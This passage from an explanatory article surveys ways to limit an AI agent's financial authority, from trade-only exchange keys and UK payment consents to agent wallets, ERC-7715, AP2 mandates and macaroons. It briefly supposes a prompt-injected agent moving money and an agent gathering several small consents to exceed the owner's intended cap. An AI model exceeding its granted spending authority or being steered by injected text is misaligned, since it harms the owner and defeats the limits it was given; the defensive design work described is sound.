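A trade-only key is still safer than one that can withdraw. With a withdrawal key, a thief can take everything in one request, and nobody can recall a cryptocurrency transfer once the network has confirmed it. A thief with a trade-only key needs accounts at the same exchange and coins to sell, and has to share the gains with anyone else who sells at the inflated price. The proceeds also stay, at least briefly, at an exchange that can see both sides of the trades and freeze the accounts. At Binance in 2018, these controls left the thieves with a loss.

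However, the exchange has to act quickly. In the GAS case, about 759 ether had left the fictitious accounts before the exchange froze them, according to the indictment quoted by Krebs on Security. At around $300 per ether, this was worth roughly $230,000, a small part of what the victims had lost. American authorities later seized more than $6 million in cash and several million in digital currency that they linked to the men's wider crimes. Krebs on Security warned that returning any of it to the victims could take years.

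Freezing the thief's accounts also does not help an owner whose account bought from traders unconnected to the thief, as happened to the Binance customers whose trades were irreversible. Withholding withdrawal permission therefore limits what a thief can keep more reliably than it limits what an owner can lose. It also does not prevent thefts from the exchange itself. EconoTimes' *Binance Probes Wider Breach After Estimated $6.3 Billion Theft* (2026) describes one in October 2026, when an attacker took an estimated $6.3 billion from Binance's own wallets.

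Some attackers plan to collect a ransom rather than take money out of the market, so freezing trading proceeds does not deter them. In October 2026, attackers broke into Onamae.com Desktop Cloud, a remote-computer rental service run by the Japanese company GMO. Many customers ran currency-trading software on these computers and had saved their account logins there. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *GMO「お名前.com デスクトップクラウド」不正アクセス 全利用者に5000円、攻撃者から金銭要求*, the attackers demanded money from GMO and threatened to keep destroying customers' balances at more than 70 brokers by placing bad orders.

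GMO refused to pay. *Forex Scam Victims Demand Answers after GMO Internet Attack* (2026) reported that one customer lost 4.3 million yen (about $26,000), nearly everything in her account, in about 50 trades over roughly three minutes at five in the morning. By mid-November GMO had received compensation claims for 2,943 accounts, totalling 2.99 billion yen, according to *GMO Cyberattack Impact Estimated at 3.05 B. Yen* (2026). The stolen logins may have allowed withdrawals too, but the attackers could have carried out their threat with trade-only keys.

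### Markets, prices and patterns

The most useful extra restriction is to limit the key to a list of liquid markets, where many people trade and a large order hardly moves the price. The thefts through GAS and Viacoin both relied on thin markets. If a key can only trade bitcoin and dollars, a thief has no realistic way to make the account pay five times the going rate.

Thin markets matter in share trading too. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Japanese Account Hijackers Make $2bn+ of Illegal Trades*, thieves who hijacked Japanese brokerage accounts in 2025 usually sold the customers' holdings and used the proceeds to buy shares in small companies. The thieves apparently already owned some of those shares and wanted to raise their price. The Japan Times counts 5,958 such transactions in the first five months of the year, worth 524 billion yen. The customers' losses would be smaller, since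 that figure is the value of the trades. Selling a well-known share at its market price costs its owner little. Most of the damage comes from the purchase that follows, which a list of permitted shares could block.

A list like this suits the rebalancing agent, which needs only one market, but it suits an agent that looks for promising new coins much less well, because those coins trade in the thinnest markets. The list also has to be combined with a ban on borrowing. The GMO customers were trading currencies on margin, which means taking positions larger than the money in the account. If a position is 20 times the size of the account, a price only 2% worse than it should be costs 40% of the account.

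A price band limits the loss on each trade in any market. The exchange refuses all or part of an order that would trade too far from a reference price. With a 10% band, the GAS order would have stopped at $19.80, and the $8,000 purchase in the worked example could have lost at most about $727.

The reference price for a band is hard to choose. If the exchange uses the latest trade, a series of small rises can raise the band along with the price. If it uses yesterday's average, it will reject legitimate orders when the whole market moves. The rebalancing agent has to buy after bitcoin falls by 30%, and a 10% band around yesterday's average would block that order. Small losses within the band can also add up. An account that loses 2% of its value on each of 50 trades has 36% left, about the same as after the single purchase at five times the worth. Price bands therefore need to be combined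 with a limit on total losses.

Market surveillance can detect patterns across accounts, which restrictions on a single key cannot. On 7 March 2018 a group of Binance accounts suddenly bought the same small coin while 31 others sold it, and only Binance could see all of them. Binance blocked withdrawals until it had finished its checks, even for customers with no part in the attack. Surveillance is harder when an attack covers many venues. The unauthorised trades in the 3Commas affair took place on several exchanges, and the GMO attackers threatened accounts at more than 70 brokers, so each firm might see only a few odd orders. Surveillance also comes too late for some owners, because it detects trades that have already happened.

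### The same loss without a thief

An honest agent can lose the $6,400 by mistake. Suppose the owner asks an AI agent to put most of the account into a new token, and the agent spends $8,000 through a market order, which buys at whatever prices are on offer. If few people are selling, the order itself drives up the price, as the order for 8,000 GAS did. The agent might pay five times the earlier price on average, leaving the owner with $1,600 of the token once the price falls back. The sellers are strangers who did nothing wrong by leaving their offers open.

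Several defences against theft are useless here. An address list has no effect, just as it has none against prompt injection. The exchange finds no suspicious accounts to freeze, and it has no more reason to reverse the trades than Binance had when its customers' accounts bought from strangers. A list of permitted markets and a price band still work, because the exchange applies them to the order regardless of why the agent placed it.

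## How do bank payment consents limit amount, payee and time?

A thief with a trade-only key can drain an account because the key lets them buy from anyone at any price. Bank payments are less exposed to this kind of theft because a bank can limit who receives money and how much. British banks do this with a payment consent, a record the bank keeps of what a customer has allowed a payment provider to do. The bank refuses any payment outside the recorded limits, whether a thief, a programming error or a misled AI agent caused it.

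### Customer, provider and bank

In open banking, banks let other firms use APIs to read customers' accounts or start payments from them. The customer decides what to allow, a regulated firm called the payment provider sends payment requests for the customer, and the bank checks the requests and moves the money. The Open Banking Implementation Entity (OBIE), which wrote the British standard, requires in *Variable Recurring Payments (VRPs)* that providers and banks sign their messages to each other, so that neither can later deny having sent one.

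An AI agent has no separate role in this arrangement. It tells a payment provider what to pay, and the provider sends the signed request to the bank. The bank therefore knows which provider is asking, but it may not know whether a person, a script or a language model chose the payment, and it doesn't see the agent's instructions.

Open banking also separates permission to read an account from permission to pay from it. A budgeting app with read access can see the customer's transactions but cannot start a payment. A payment provider can start payments and ask the bank whether the account holds enough for a particular amount, but that permission does not let it read the customer's statements. Robinhood is less strict, since an agent allowed to trade in one account can read all the customer's other accounts.

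Read access needs renewing more often than permission to pay. According to Open Banking UK's *Variable Recurring Payments / Sweeping FAQs*, the rule that customers must log in again every 90 days applies only to services that read accounts, while a payment consent can last indefinitely. One justification for this difference is that a payment consent has caps, whereas read access has no comparable limits.

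### From proposal to payment

With a variable recurring payment (VRP), the customer gives one lasting consent, and the provider can then start payments of different sizes at different times without the customer logging in to the bank for each one. Suppose an owner in Britain wants an AI agent to move spare cash from a current account to a savings account, up to £100 per payment and £300 per month. Open Banking UK's *Variable Recurring Payments API Profile* describes how this would work.

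The provider and the owner first agree on the limits. The provider can suggest figures, but it must let the owner change them. The provider then sends the proposed consent to the bank, which checks that the values are valid, stores them and returns an identifier. The consent is still waiting for authorisation, because the bank has only the provider's claim that the owner agreed.

The provider now sends the owner to the bank's website or app. The bank logs the owner in and shows the consent it received. The owner chooses which account to pay from, if they haven't already, and accepts or rejects the consent as a whole. If they accept, the bank marks the consent as authorised and gives the provider an access token that lasts as long as the consent does.

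From then on, the provider includes the consent's identifier with every payment request. If the agent asks for £80, the bank checks the amount against the £100 limit, adds it to that month's total, and makes the payment. The bank refuses a request for £120. The provider also has a duty not to send that request, so both firms check each payment against the same limits.

Reviewing the consent at the bank protects the owner against earlier mistakes and dishonesty. If the agent helped fill in the form and entered £3,000 a month instead of £300, the owner could catch it on a screen that neither the agent nor the provider controls. However, the owner cannot change a single limit there. They have to go back to the provider and start again, so an owner in a hurry may accept a higher limit than they need.

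### What a consent can limit

Open Banking UK's *Domestic VRP consents* lists all the limits, called control parameters, and the payment details that must stay the same each time. The main ones are below, with values the savings agent might have.

| Setting | Effect | Savings agent |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum single amount | Caps each payment; compulsory | £100 |
| Limits per period | Cap the total for a day, week, fortnight, month, half-year or year; at least one is compulsory | £300 per calendar month |
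| Start and end dates | Say when the provider may use the consent; optional | Six months |
| Payee | Names the account that receives the money; compulsory for transfers between the customer's own accounts | The owner's savings account |
| Type of payment | Separates transfers between the customer's own accounts from other payments; compulsory | Own accounts |

Limits per period need a rule for when a period begins. The provider and owner can choose calendar months, and the bank then reduces the limit for the first, incomplete month. In the standard's example, the customer agrees to £300 per calendar month on 6 June. Counting the 6th, 25 of June's 30 days remain, so the limit for the rest of June is £300 × 25/30, or £250. It rises to £300 on 1 July. The same calculation turns £500 per calendar year into £286.30 for the 209 days from 6 June to the end of the year.

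Monthly limits can instead run from the day of the consent. If a customer agrees to a limit of £500 a month on 5 June, the first month runs to 4 July, with the full £500 available.

With either method, an agent can spend two months' allowance in two days. If the savings agent has moved nothing in July, it can make three £100 payments on 31 July and three more on 1 August, totalling £600. Coinbase's trading limit avoids this because it always covers the previous 24 hours. A bank customer can reduce the problem by putting several limits in one consent. A weekly limit of £100 would cap the two-day total at £100, or at £200 if a new week began on 1 August.

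The bank counts outgoing payments toward the limit and does not subtract money that is returned. If the agent sends £100 by mistake and the recipient returns it, the agent has still used £100 of that month's £300. Payments that the bank rejects do not count. The control parameters have no field for the number of payments, so the agent could move £300 in three payments or in 300 payments of £1.

A bank may refuse a payment even when it is within the consent's limit. For example, the owner might approve single payments of up to £5,000 from an account with an online limit of £2,000. Open Banking UK tells the bank to accept that consent, then refuse any payment above £2,000 when the provider requests it.

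The end date is optional, and without one the consent never expires. A bank is not allowed to cancel a consent because it has gone unused, even for more than 13 months. The provider is supposed to look for forgotten consents and decide whether to cancel them or warn the customer. Binance.US's 90-day rule for unused keys is stricter. An owner who wants to try the savings agent for six months should therefore set the end date when giving consent.

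The payee setting is the biggest improvement on a trade-only key. A prompt injection could make the savings agent move £300 the day before the rent is due, which might cost the owner overdraft fees. But the money would go to the owner's savings account, so the attacker would gain nothing. Fixing the payee helps less when the payee is a company. OBIE gives the example of a homeowner who lets an electricity supplier take up to £100 a month. If the supplier takes £100 for £40 of electricity, the bank can't detect the overcharge, because the payment is within the limit and goes to the right company, and the bank has no access to the meter.

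British law gives providers a reason to keep these limits tight. A provider needs the customer's explicit consent to a payment and may not change the amount or payee the customer specified. A customer who agrees to a VRP does not yet know the amounts of later payments. OBIE said the customer can still count as having consented to each payment if the payee is fixed, the number or frequency of payments is capped, and their value has clear limits. A provider that asks for far more than it needs weakens its argument that the customer consented. With an exchange key, by contrast, least privilege is usually only advice to the owner.

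OBIE's conditions require limits to be "sufficiently narrow", but leave the provider and customer to interpret that phrase. The consent also has no standard field for the number of payments, so a bank has to infer from the amounts whether their frequency is capped.

### Why a scope is not enough

Banks already use OAuth, but every firm that starts variable recurring payments has the same scope, "payments". Open Banking UK calls OAuth's scopes "coarse-grained" and notes that a firm's available scopes are set when it registers its software, before any particular customer is involved. OAuth also has no standard way to write a scope for a particular amount on a particular date. A bank could invent one scope for £300 a month and another for £310, but it would need separate versions for every payee and end date.

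The British standard solves this by using both a scope and a consent record. The scope shows that the provider may use the payment API at all, while the consent record holds the amount, payee and dates for one customer. When the provider sends the customer to the bank, it includes the record's identifier so the bank can display and later enforce the right limits.

*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023), the internet standard RFC 9396, describes a general version of the idea. An application adds an "authorization_details" field to its request for access. The field contains one or more structured entries, each with a type that determines which other details belong in it. In the payment example, the entry gives an amount of 123.50 euros and the merchant's name and account. The server that handles the login can show those details to the owner, and it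 attaches the approved version to the token.

A rich authorisation request differs from the British method in two ways. It can carry the consent details itself, whereas a British provider first stores the consent at the bank and then refers to it. The owner may also approve less than the application asked for, if the server offers that choice, while a British bank customer must accept or reject the whole consent.

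The format also works for permissions unrelated to payments, such as Lodderstedt and colleagues' example of an application that needs to read one directory and write to one file. Auth0's customer-support agent could request permission for refunds of up to $50, instead of for every change to the billing system. Rich Authorization Requests standardise only how an application asks for permission, so the company behind the billing system would first have to define a refund type with a maximum amount, and then write the code that checks each refund against it. A programmer can easily add a field for the $50 limit, but nobody has a field for a condition such as "only if the customer deserves it".

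### Withdrawing and changing a consent

The owner of the savings account can revoke the consent through the provider or the bank. If they revoke it through the provider, the provider must stop sending payments and delete the consent record at the bank. If they revoke it through the bank, the bank must refuse all further payments under that consent, act to end the provider's access and make a notice available to the provider.

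If the owner can't trust the provider, it is safer to cancel at the bank, which can enforce the cancellation without the provider's cooperation. If the owner cancels through the provider instead, a criminal who has broken into the provider's systems could keep sending payments, and the bank would carry them out until it received the request to delete the consent.

Revoking access at the bank or at the provider does not recall a payment that the provider has already started, so that payment may still arrive. An owner who revoked access at the bank can restore the same consent by logging in again if it has not expired and its limits have not changed, but one who revoked access at the provider has to set up a new consent.

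Open Banking Limited's *cVRP Rulebook* (2025), a draft for payments to businesses, describes one dashboard at the bank and another at the provider. The bank's dashboard shows which providers have access to the customer's accounts there, and the provider's dashboard shows the consents the customer has given it. Someone with two banks and three providers would have five dashboards, but could cut off every provider using only the two at the banks.

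Nobody can edit the limits of an existing consent. The standard's update commands only convert a record to a newer version of the standard, and the bank must reject an update that changes an amount or a date. To raise a limit, the owner must go back to the bank's site or app and approve a new consent. This is a good rule for AI agents. If the savings agent keeps running into the £300 limit, it cannot raise the limit to £500, even with the provider's help. It has to persuade the owner, who will see the new figure on the bank's screen.

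The rule is less convenient for ordinary bills. If a cold winter pushes the £100 electricity bill to £130, the payment fails until the customer authorises a new consent. Lowering a limit is also awkward, because the owner has to create a new consent and revoke the old one. If the owner adds a £300 consent but forgets to revoke the £500 one, both remain valid, and the provider can take £800 a month.

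### Several consents and the provider's word

That £800 is possible because a bank must let a customer have several consents on the same account, even with one provider and one payee, and it applies each consent's limit separately. Two consents of £500 a month allow payments of up to £1,000 a month, although the owner never approved a figure above £500. An agent cannot create the second consent by itself, because the owner has to log in and accept it. But it could ask for several modest consents over a few months, each of which would seem reasonable at the time.

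A cap on total VRP payments from the account would fix this, but the standard applies its limits to each consent separately, and banks are not allowed to add their own control parameters for transfers between a customer's accounts. The bank's ordinary limits on online payments still apply, but they may be much higher than what the owner wants an agent to spend. An owner can set a firmer limit by opening a separate account with no overdraft for the agent's payments and keeping £500 in it.

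The bank also depends on the provider to describe the payment honestly. In British payments, "sweeping" means automatically moving money between the same customer's accounts. Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), requires nine banks to allow VRPs for sweeping. VRPs for other purposes require a commercial agreement between the provider and the bank, so the provider has a reason to label doubtful cases as sweeping.

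The provider labels a payment as sweeping and has to prove it only if someone asks. The provider is also responsible for checking that both accounts belong to the same person. If a bank suspects a false label, it is supposed to discuss it with the provider and then report it to the standards body, which investigates and makes a recommendation. Open Banking UK does not expect the bank to cut off the provider on its own in the meantime, because customers may depend on the service.

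Honest providers can also find the line hard to draw. Sweeping includes transfers to a savings account but not transfers into investments. A transfer to savings doesn't qualify if the account automatically invests the money on arrival, but it still qualifies if the customer later decides to invest the money by hand. As with trade-only keys, permitted steps can add up to a forbidden result, and the bank sees only the first transfer.

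An AI agent would fall between those two cases. Suppose a customer tells the agent to build up savings and invest them when prices look low. The agent sweeps £100 on Monday and buys shares with it on Thursday. No fixed rule triggered the purchase when the money arrived, but the customer did not specifically request it either. Open Banking UK's test is whether the second transfer is completely independent of the first, and a bank that sees only Monday's payment cannot apply that test.

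### Open-ended consents in the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates has a type of consent that leaves almost all these limits to the provider. Open Finance UAE's *Payments with Open Beneficiaries and optional Delegated Authentication* describes a long-lasting consent in which the payee, amount and timing can all vary. Suggested uses include contactless payments in shops and charging drivers by reading their number plates. A fixed payee would not work for parking because drivers cannot list every car park in advance.

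When the customer approves such a consent, the bank has to show the provider's name, the account, a reference, the currency and the expiry date. It shows no maximum amount because the bank's record has none. A shared platform between the provider and the bank checks that the consent is valid and unexpired, and the bank applies the same limits as to any other payment from that account.

The customer sets the other limits in the provider's app. These limits can cap each payment, the total value and the number of payments, both for a given period and over the life of the consent. Open Finance UAE states that neither the bank nor the shared platform can check these figures. In return for the wider authority, the provider is liable for a range of disputes over the payments.

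A provider can enforce rules that a bank would struggle with. In one Open Finance UAE example, the provider automatically approves a gym's charges during opening hours but flags a request made at 3 a.m. or from another city. It can also keep a list of approved shops, or ask the customer about an unusually large charge. Such rules are much closer to what an owner wants than a limit like "£300 a month to this account" is.

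The drawback is that one firm now both sends the payments and checks them. In Britain, a thief who takes over a provider still faces the limits at the bank. In the Emirates, the thief could ignore the customer's limits, because only the provider's computers enforce them. If the provider also makes the AI agent, the customer depends on a single company for both the agent's choices and the limits on them. The customer may recover the money afterwards through liability rules, but those rules don't stop the payment.

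Britain allows something similar on a smaller scale. For payments other than sweeping, a bank can accept a consent without a payee or limits, but only if it has a suitable contract with the provider. The provider then fills in the payee and limits when it requests each payment. The Emirati consent also has the advantage that customers can amend some of its terms in a dashboard, provided they log in to the bank and approve the change.

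### Commercial payments and AI agents in 2026

Most VRPs in Britain have been for sweeping. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA and PSR joint update on delivery* reports that by the end of 2025 VRPs made up 16% of open-banking payments, with much of the growth from sweeping. Commercial VRPs, which pay businesses, needed banks and providers to agree on fees and rules. Thirty-one firms set up a company for this, the UK Payments Initiative (UKPI).

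In *Commercial variable recurring payments* (2025), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, expected the first live payments under the scheme in early 2026. The payment company GoCardless and the supplier Jellyfish Energy completed a first live recurring payment by late March, according to FF News' *Recurring Pay by Bank Hits a Major Milestone* (2026). UKPI officially launched its scheme on 2 June, according to FF News' *UK Banks and Fintechs Join Forces to Launch New Payment Scheme* (2026). Open banking was then handling more than 37 million payments a month, the great majority of them one-off.

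The FCA said the scheme's first wave covers lower-risk uses, such as utilities, financial services and payments to government. Online shopping comes later. In May, Payment Expert's *Exploring the UK's cVRP moment* (2026) warned that getting there would take longer than many had hoped. The banking trade body UK Finance has since published a proposal for the commercial terms of a second wave. The FCA plans to consult on long-term rules by the end of 2026 if Parliament grants it the powers, according to its *Open banking takes next step forward*.

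Payment companies already suggest commercial VRPs for AI agents. Yapily's *How PSPs can prepare for agentic commerce* recommends them for giving an agent lasting authority within strict limits. GoCardless makes a similar case in Trade Treasury Payments' *The race for the default*, citing its own research that 61% of payers would trust an AI agent with payments, but only with guardrails of this kind. Both companies sell bank payments, so their recommendations are not evidence that anyone is using VRPs this way.

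Actual use is still at the trial stage. GoCardless has joined an FCA programme for testing AI in live conditions. *The three levels of agentic autonomy* (Hilali, 2026) explains that in August the regulator chose 21 firms for another programme, with a particular focus on payments by agents. By October the FCA was planning a framework to cover an agent's identity, its delegated authority and who is accountable for it, according to *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (PYMNTS, 2026).

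On 27 November the payment provider TrueLayer announced what it called Britain's first payment by an AI agent directly from a bank account. An agent run by the pizza chain Papa Johns helped a customer with an order, then paid from the bank account the customer had linked to their Papa Johns account. Lloyds and NatWest were among the banks that took part. *Papa John's AI agent pays from a bank account* (Dina, 2026) described the payment as part of an FCA pilot. The first wave of the UKPI scheme was not designed for ordinary retail purchases such as pizza, so the demonstration provides little evidence about whether that scheme is ready for agents.

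A payment consent is easier to set up when the customer knows in advance who will receive the money. A consent for Papa Johns could name the company and allow £30 an order and £60 a month. If the customer instead asks an agent to find the best dinner nearby for under £30, the payee depends on what the agent finds. If the consent only covered fixed payees, the customer would have to visit the bank's app whenever the agent picked a new restaurant. An open-ended consent would avoid those visits, but the bank would no longer know which restaurants or amounts to refuse.

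## How can an owner let an agent sign without the main key?

A payment consent works because the bank that records the limits also makes the payment. An owner who trades on a blockchain, or whose agent shops with merchants the owner has never dealt with, often has no single firm that does both. Such an owner can instead give the agent a signed statement of its limits, which anyone who receives a request from the agent can check.

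Such a statement carries a digital signature like the ones Binance accepts from owners with key pairs. Software creates the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

The owner keeps the main private key and has the agent create its own key pair. The owner then uses the main key to sign a statement such as "the holder of this second key may trade in my account until 31 January". The agent signs each order with its own key. Whoever receives the order checks both signatures and confirms that the statement covers the order and has not expired.

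Keeping the main key away from the agent matters most on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. A blockchain account's private key usually gives complete control of the account, so anyone who copies it can take everything, and no company can issue the owner a new one.

### Agent wallets on Hyperliquid

Hyperliquid is a cryptocurrency exchange that runs on its own blockchain. Its main product is perpetual futures, which let traders bet on an asset's price without owning it, often with positions larger than the money they put in. Hyperliquid calls its delegated keys "API wallets" or "agent wallets", although they hold no money.

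According to Hyperliquid's *Exchange endpoint*, the owner signs an approval containing the address of the agent's key, an optional name and a nonce (a number that Hyperliquid accepts only once). The owner can set an expiry date up to 180 days away by writing it after the name. An account can have one unnamed key and three named ones, plus two more for each sub-account.

*Hyperliquid agent wallets and nonce state machine* (2026), by Chainstack, a company that runs blockchain servers, explains how Hyperliquid processes an order. Hyperliquid uses the signature to identify the key that made it, finds the account that approved that key, and applies the order to that account. The signature also covers the choice of account, so nobody who handles the order in transit can redirect it to one of the owner's sub-accounts.

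Privy's *Hyperliquid guide* explains that withdrawals from Hyperliquid need the main key's signature, so an agent cannot make them with its own key. According to Chainstack's *Hyperliquid user-signed actions*, an agent can place and cancel orders and change leverage (the ratio of a position to the money behind it), but cannot send money to others or approve further agents. The agent can also move money between the owner's balances, such as from spot trading to futures, because Hyperliquid requires the destination address to match the source. Hyperliquid therefore separates the power to move money between an owner's balances from the power to send it to others, while Coinbase's Transfer permission grants both.

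A thief who copies an agent wallet can still drain the account through bad trades, as with a trade-only key, and can do it faster by raising the leverage. Hyperliquid's approval has no field for permitted markets, order sizes or leverage. The exchange Aster has a similar approval, but the owner can add permissions and a list of IP addresses to it.

A sub-account may not limit the loss either. Hyperliquid's *Nonces and API wallets* explains that an approved key can sign for the main account or any of its sub-accounts. An owner can instead limit how much the agent can trade with by putting that money in a separate main account.

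Chainstack recommends that a language model never hold the agent's key. The model proposes an order, such as buying 0.01 ether at $1,800, and ordinary code checks it against the owner's rules on markets, size and price. A separate signing program signs the order only if it passes. This adds the limits missing from the approval, but the owner's own computers enforce them, so an attacker who gains access to the signing program can ignore them.

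Agent wallets are an established feature. Hyperliquid, which reports billions of dollars of trading a day, recommends a separate one for each trading program.

### Spending permissions on Ethereum

An ordinary account on the Ethereum blockchain has one private key, and the network carries out any valid transaction signed with it. ERC-4337, a standard for programmable accounts, lets a program serve as the account and determine which signatures to accept. The program can accept the owner's main key for everything and a second key, called a session key, for only a few actions during a limited period.

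*ERC-7715* (Isailovic, Rein and colleagues, 2024) proposes a common way for applications to ask for such permissions. It is meant to spare owners from approving every transaction and to let applications act while the owner is offline, as a subscription or an automated trade requires.

In their worked example, an application asks Bob's wallet for an allowance of 1 ether, valid for one hour. The wallet shows Bob the request. If he agrees, it sends the application the address of a program called the delegation manager and a string that identifies the permission. The application then sends the manager that string with a request to pay 0.5 ether, and the manager has Bob's account make the payment, leaving 0.5 ether of the allowance. If the application asked for another 0.6 ether, or made another request after two hours, a correctly built wallet would refuse.

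The proposal specifies how an application and a wallet communicate, and leaves enforcement to the wallet's developer. The application can specify whether the wallet may adjust the amount, but it still has to check the response because the terms may differ from those it requested. In one of the proposal's examples, the application forbids adjustments, but the wallet returns an allowance 65,536 times the amount requested. This is probably a mistake, but software that copied it would be dangerous.

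MetaMask's *Advanced Permissions (ERC-7715)* describes a working system in which an owner can let an application spend 10 USDC a day for a month to buy ether. The application uses a session account that holds no money. If a thief steals that account's key on the third day of a 30-day permission, before the application has spent that day's allowance, the thief can take at most 280 USDC over the remaining 28 days. With the owner's main key, the thief could empty the wallet.

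MetaMask's confirmation screen shows the start time, the amount and the length of each period. If those are the permission's only terms, the wallet will enforce a limit of 10 USDC a day but will not make sure that the application uses the money to buy ether. A British bank consent for transfers between the owner's accounts is tighter because it also fixes the payee.

The screen is still an improvement on plain delegations, which the application writes and the owner signs in a form people can't read. MetaMask does not let its browser extension sign plain delegations, because one without limits can expose the whole wallet.

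ERC-7715 is still a draft, but wallets have begun to support it. MetaMask supports it only with a recent version of its software and an upgraded account. TokenPocket's *EIP-7715 account with permissions* lists BNB Chain as the only blockchain where it works and marks Ethereum as "coming soon". AWS, Amazon's cloud business, documents a similar arrangement for AI agents, in which the owner chooses which wallets an agent may sign for and how long each grant lasts.

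### Signing for the contents of a purchase

An allowance of 10 USDC limits how much the agent spends but not what it buys. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) ties the owner's signature to the purchase itself. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls each signed authorisation a mandate. A checkout mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate shows the firms handling the payment what the agent may spend.

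Suppose an owner wants two concert tickets. If the owner is present, the agent fills a basket and the merchant signs a description of it, including the price. The agent puts a hash of that description, a short fingerprint calculated from the text, into both mandates. The owner then reviews and signs the mandates on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, a screen run by ordinary code. No language model may operate this screen, because AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker.

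The merchant compares the signed mandate with its own basket, and the payment processor checks that the payment mandate has the same fingerprint. If someone changes the price from $180 to $190 after the owner signs, the description produces a different fingerprint and the check fails.

If the tickets go on sale while the owner is asleep, the owner can sign "open" mandates in advance. These might allow two tickets to that concert for up to $200, bought before noon on Friday. They also contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copies the mandates can't use them without the agent's private key. When the tickets go on sale, the agent gets the merchant's signed basket for $180 and uses its private key to sign "closed" mandates for that exact purchase.

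AP2's *Flow Examples* describes the next steps. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, the firm that supplies the payment details. That firm checks the $180 against the owner's limits and issues a token for the payment. The agent gives the token and the checkout mandates to the merchant, which checks the tickets against the owner's conditions and starts the payment. Each firm receives only the conditions it needs for its check, so the merchant need not learn that the owner would have paid $200.

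A merchant can also return an error for an unresolved condition and have the owner approve the final basket. Software can only check exact conditions, so anyone who adds a new kind of condition to AP2 must specify the steps for evaluating it. "No more than $200" is easy to check, but "good seats" would need a definition, such as a list of acceptable rows.

AP2 is still developing. Its first version covered card-type payments with the owner present, and version 0.2 added purchases in the owner's absence. Google has donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that writes login standards (Google, *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). An Alliance working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is using it as a starting point for its own specifications. AP2 is also an optional part of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for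 connecting shopping agents with merchants (UCP, *AP2 Mandates*).

### Passing on part of the authority

An agent may need help from another agent. A travel-booking program with $500 to spend might use a second program to book airport transfers for up to $100. The first program should be able to pass on part of its authority without further approval from the owner, but never more than it has. Computer scientists call this attenuation.

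Birgisson and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, designed a token that works this way. The service that will later check the token has a secret key, K. It calculates a first signature from K and the token's serial number with HMAC, the kind of function that Binance uses to check orders. To add a restriction, the holder uses the current signature as the key and the text of the restriction as the message:

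- s₀ = HMAC(K, serial number)
- s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "spend at most $500 in total")
- s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "spend at most $100 in total")

The owner gives agent A the token with the $500 restriction and the signature s₁. Agent A adds the $100 restriction and gives agent B the longer token with s₂, but keeps s₁ to itself. When B presents the token, the service starts from K, repeats the calculation and compares the result with s₂.

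If B deletes the $100 restriction, it needs s₁ to make the token valid, but it cannot compute s₁ from s₂. B can add a third restriction, "spend at most $1,000 in total", but the $100 restriction still applies because the service enforces every restriction in the token.

The calculation protects the text of the limits, but the service also has to count the spending. Each purchase by B must count towards both limits, as in this sequence:

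| Request | Total under the $500 limit | Total under the $100 limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B asks to spend $120 | $120 | $120 | Refused |
| B asks to spend $60 | $60 | $60 | Accepted |
| A asks to spend $420 | $480 | Not affected | Accepted |
| B asks to spend $30 | $510 | $90 | Refused |

The last request is within B's own limit but would take the two agents' combined spending past the owner's $500. A service that kept a separate count for each token would accept it. With such a service, Agent A could create ten $100 tokens and give them to ten helpers, who could spend $1,000 between them on top of A's own $500. British banks have a similar problem when one account has several consents, but there the owner must approve each consent.

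Macaroons suit a service that checks its own tokens, because checking a token requires the secret key K. They would not work for AP2 in this form, since any merchant who could check a token could also forge one. Public-key signatures avoid this problem because the key that checks a signature cannot create one.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes CAPMAS, a system that combines macaroons with software that chooses an agent's permissions from the meaning of its task. Attenuation guarantees that B gets no more authority than A had, but not that $100 was a sensible amount for airport transfers or that B needed to spend anything.

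Not every design allows this kind of delegation. Hyperliquid's agents cannot approve other agents. This prevents long chains, but the owner has to approve every helper. AP2's specification leaves delegation between agents for later. ERC-7715 uses "attenuate" for any change a wallet makes to a requested permission, including an increase, so the term does not guarantee a reduction there.

### Credentials that name the owner and the agent

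A shop or hospital may need to know more about an AI agent than its spending limit. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a signed credential that identifies the owner, the particular agent and what the owner allows it to do. A service could use the credential to confirm that it is dealing with an AI agent and that the owner has permitted the requested action. The proposal extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related standard that lets one website confirm a person's identity to another.

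South and colleagues describe an agent that books a holiday. The owner could put a credit card number in the prompt and ask the model to stay within a budget, but would depend on the model's reliability and its resistance to attack. With a credential, the owner could limit the agent to certain booking services, which store the card and enforce the spending limit themselves.

The credential can also describe what the agent is unable to do. In another of the paper's examples, a doctor uses a text-only agent in a telemedicine system. The agent logs in with the doctor's ordinary credentials, so the system treats it as able to use the whole patient record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent makes a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard warning, which the doctor overlooks. If the credential had listed the agent as text-only, the system could have prompted a person to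 review the video.

South and colleagues also suggest giving an assistant separate credentials for work and private life. A service could then stop the assistant from using an employer's documents to fill in a personal form. Most organisations do not yet give each agent even one identity of its own.

Their proposal lets owners describe permissions in everyday language, which software then turns into exact rules. The conversion is a weak point because, as Zhou and Zhang note, such rules are correct only if they preserve the restriction the person intended. An owner who writes "don't spend much on hotels" could get a limit of $80 or $300 a night, and the signature would be valid either way.

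Naming the owner in a credential also reduces their privacy. If every credential contains the same personal identifier, services can compare records and work out what a person's different agents have been doing. A shop that sells concert tickets usually needs to know that someone has authorised the payment, but not who that person is.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid owner's signature on the ticket mandate shows that the main key signed those exact terms, and a valid agent's signature shows that the agent's key signed that exact purchase. The signed mandate would disprove an owner who later claimed to have set a limit of $100, or a merchant who claimed that the owner agreed to $250. AP2 also requires signed receipts, so each side can produce the authorisation and the result in a dispute.

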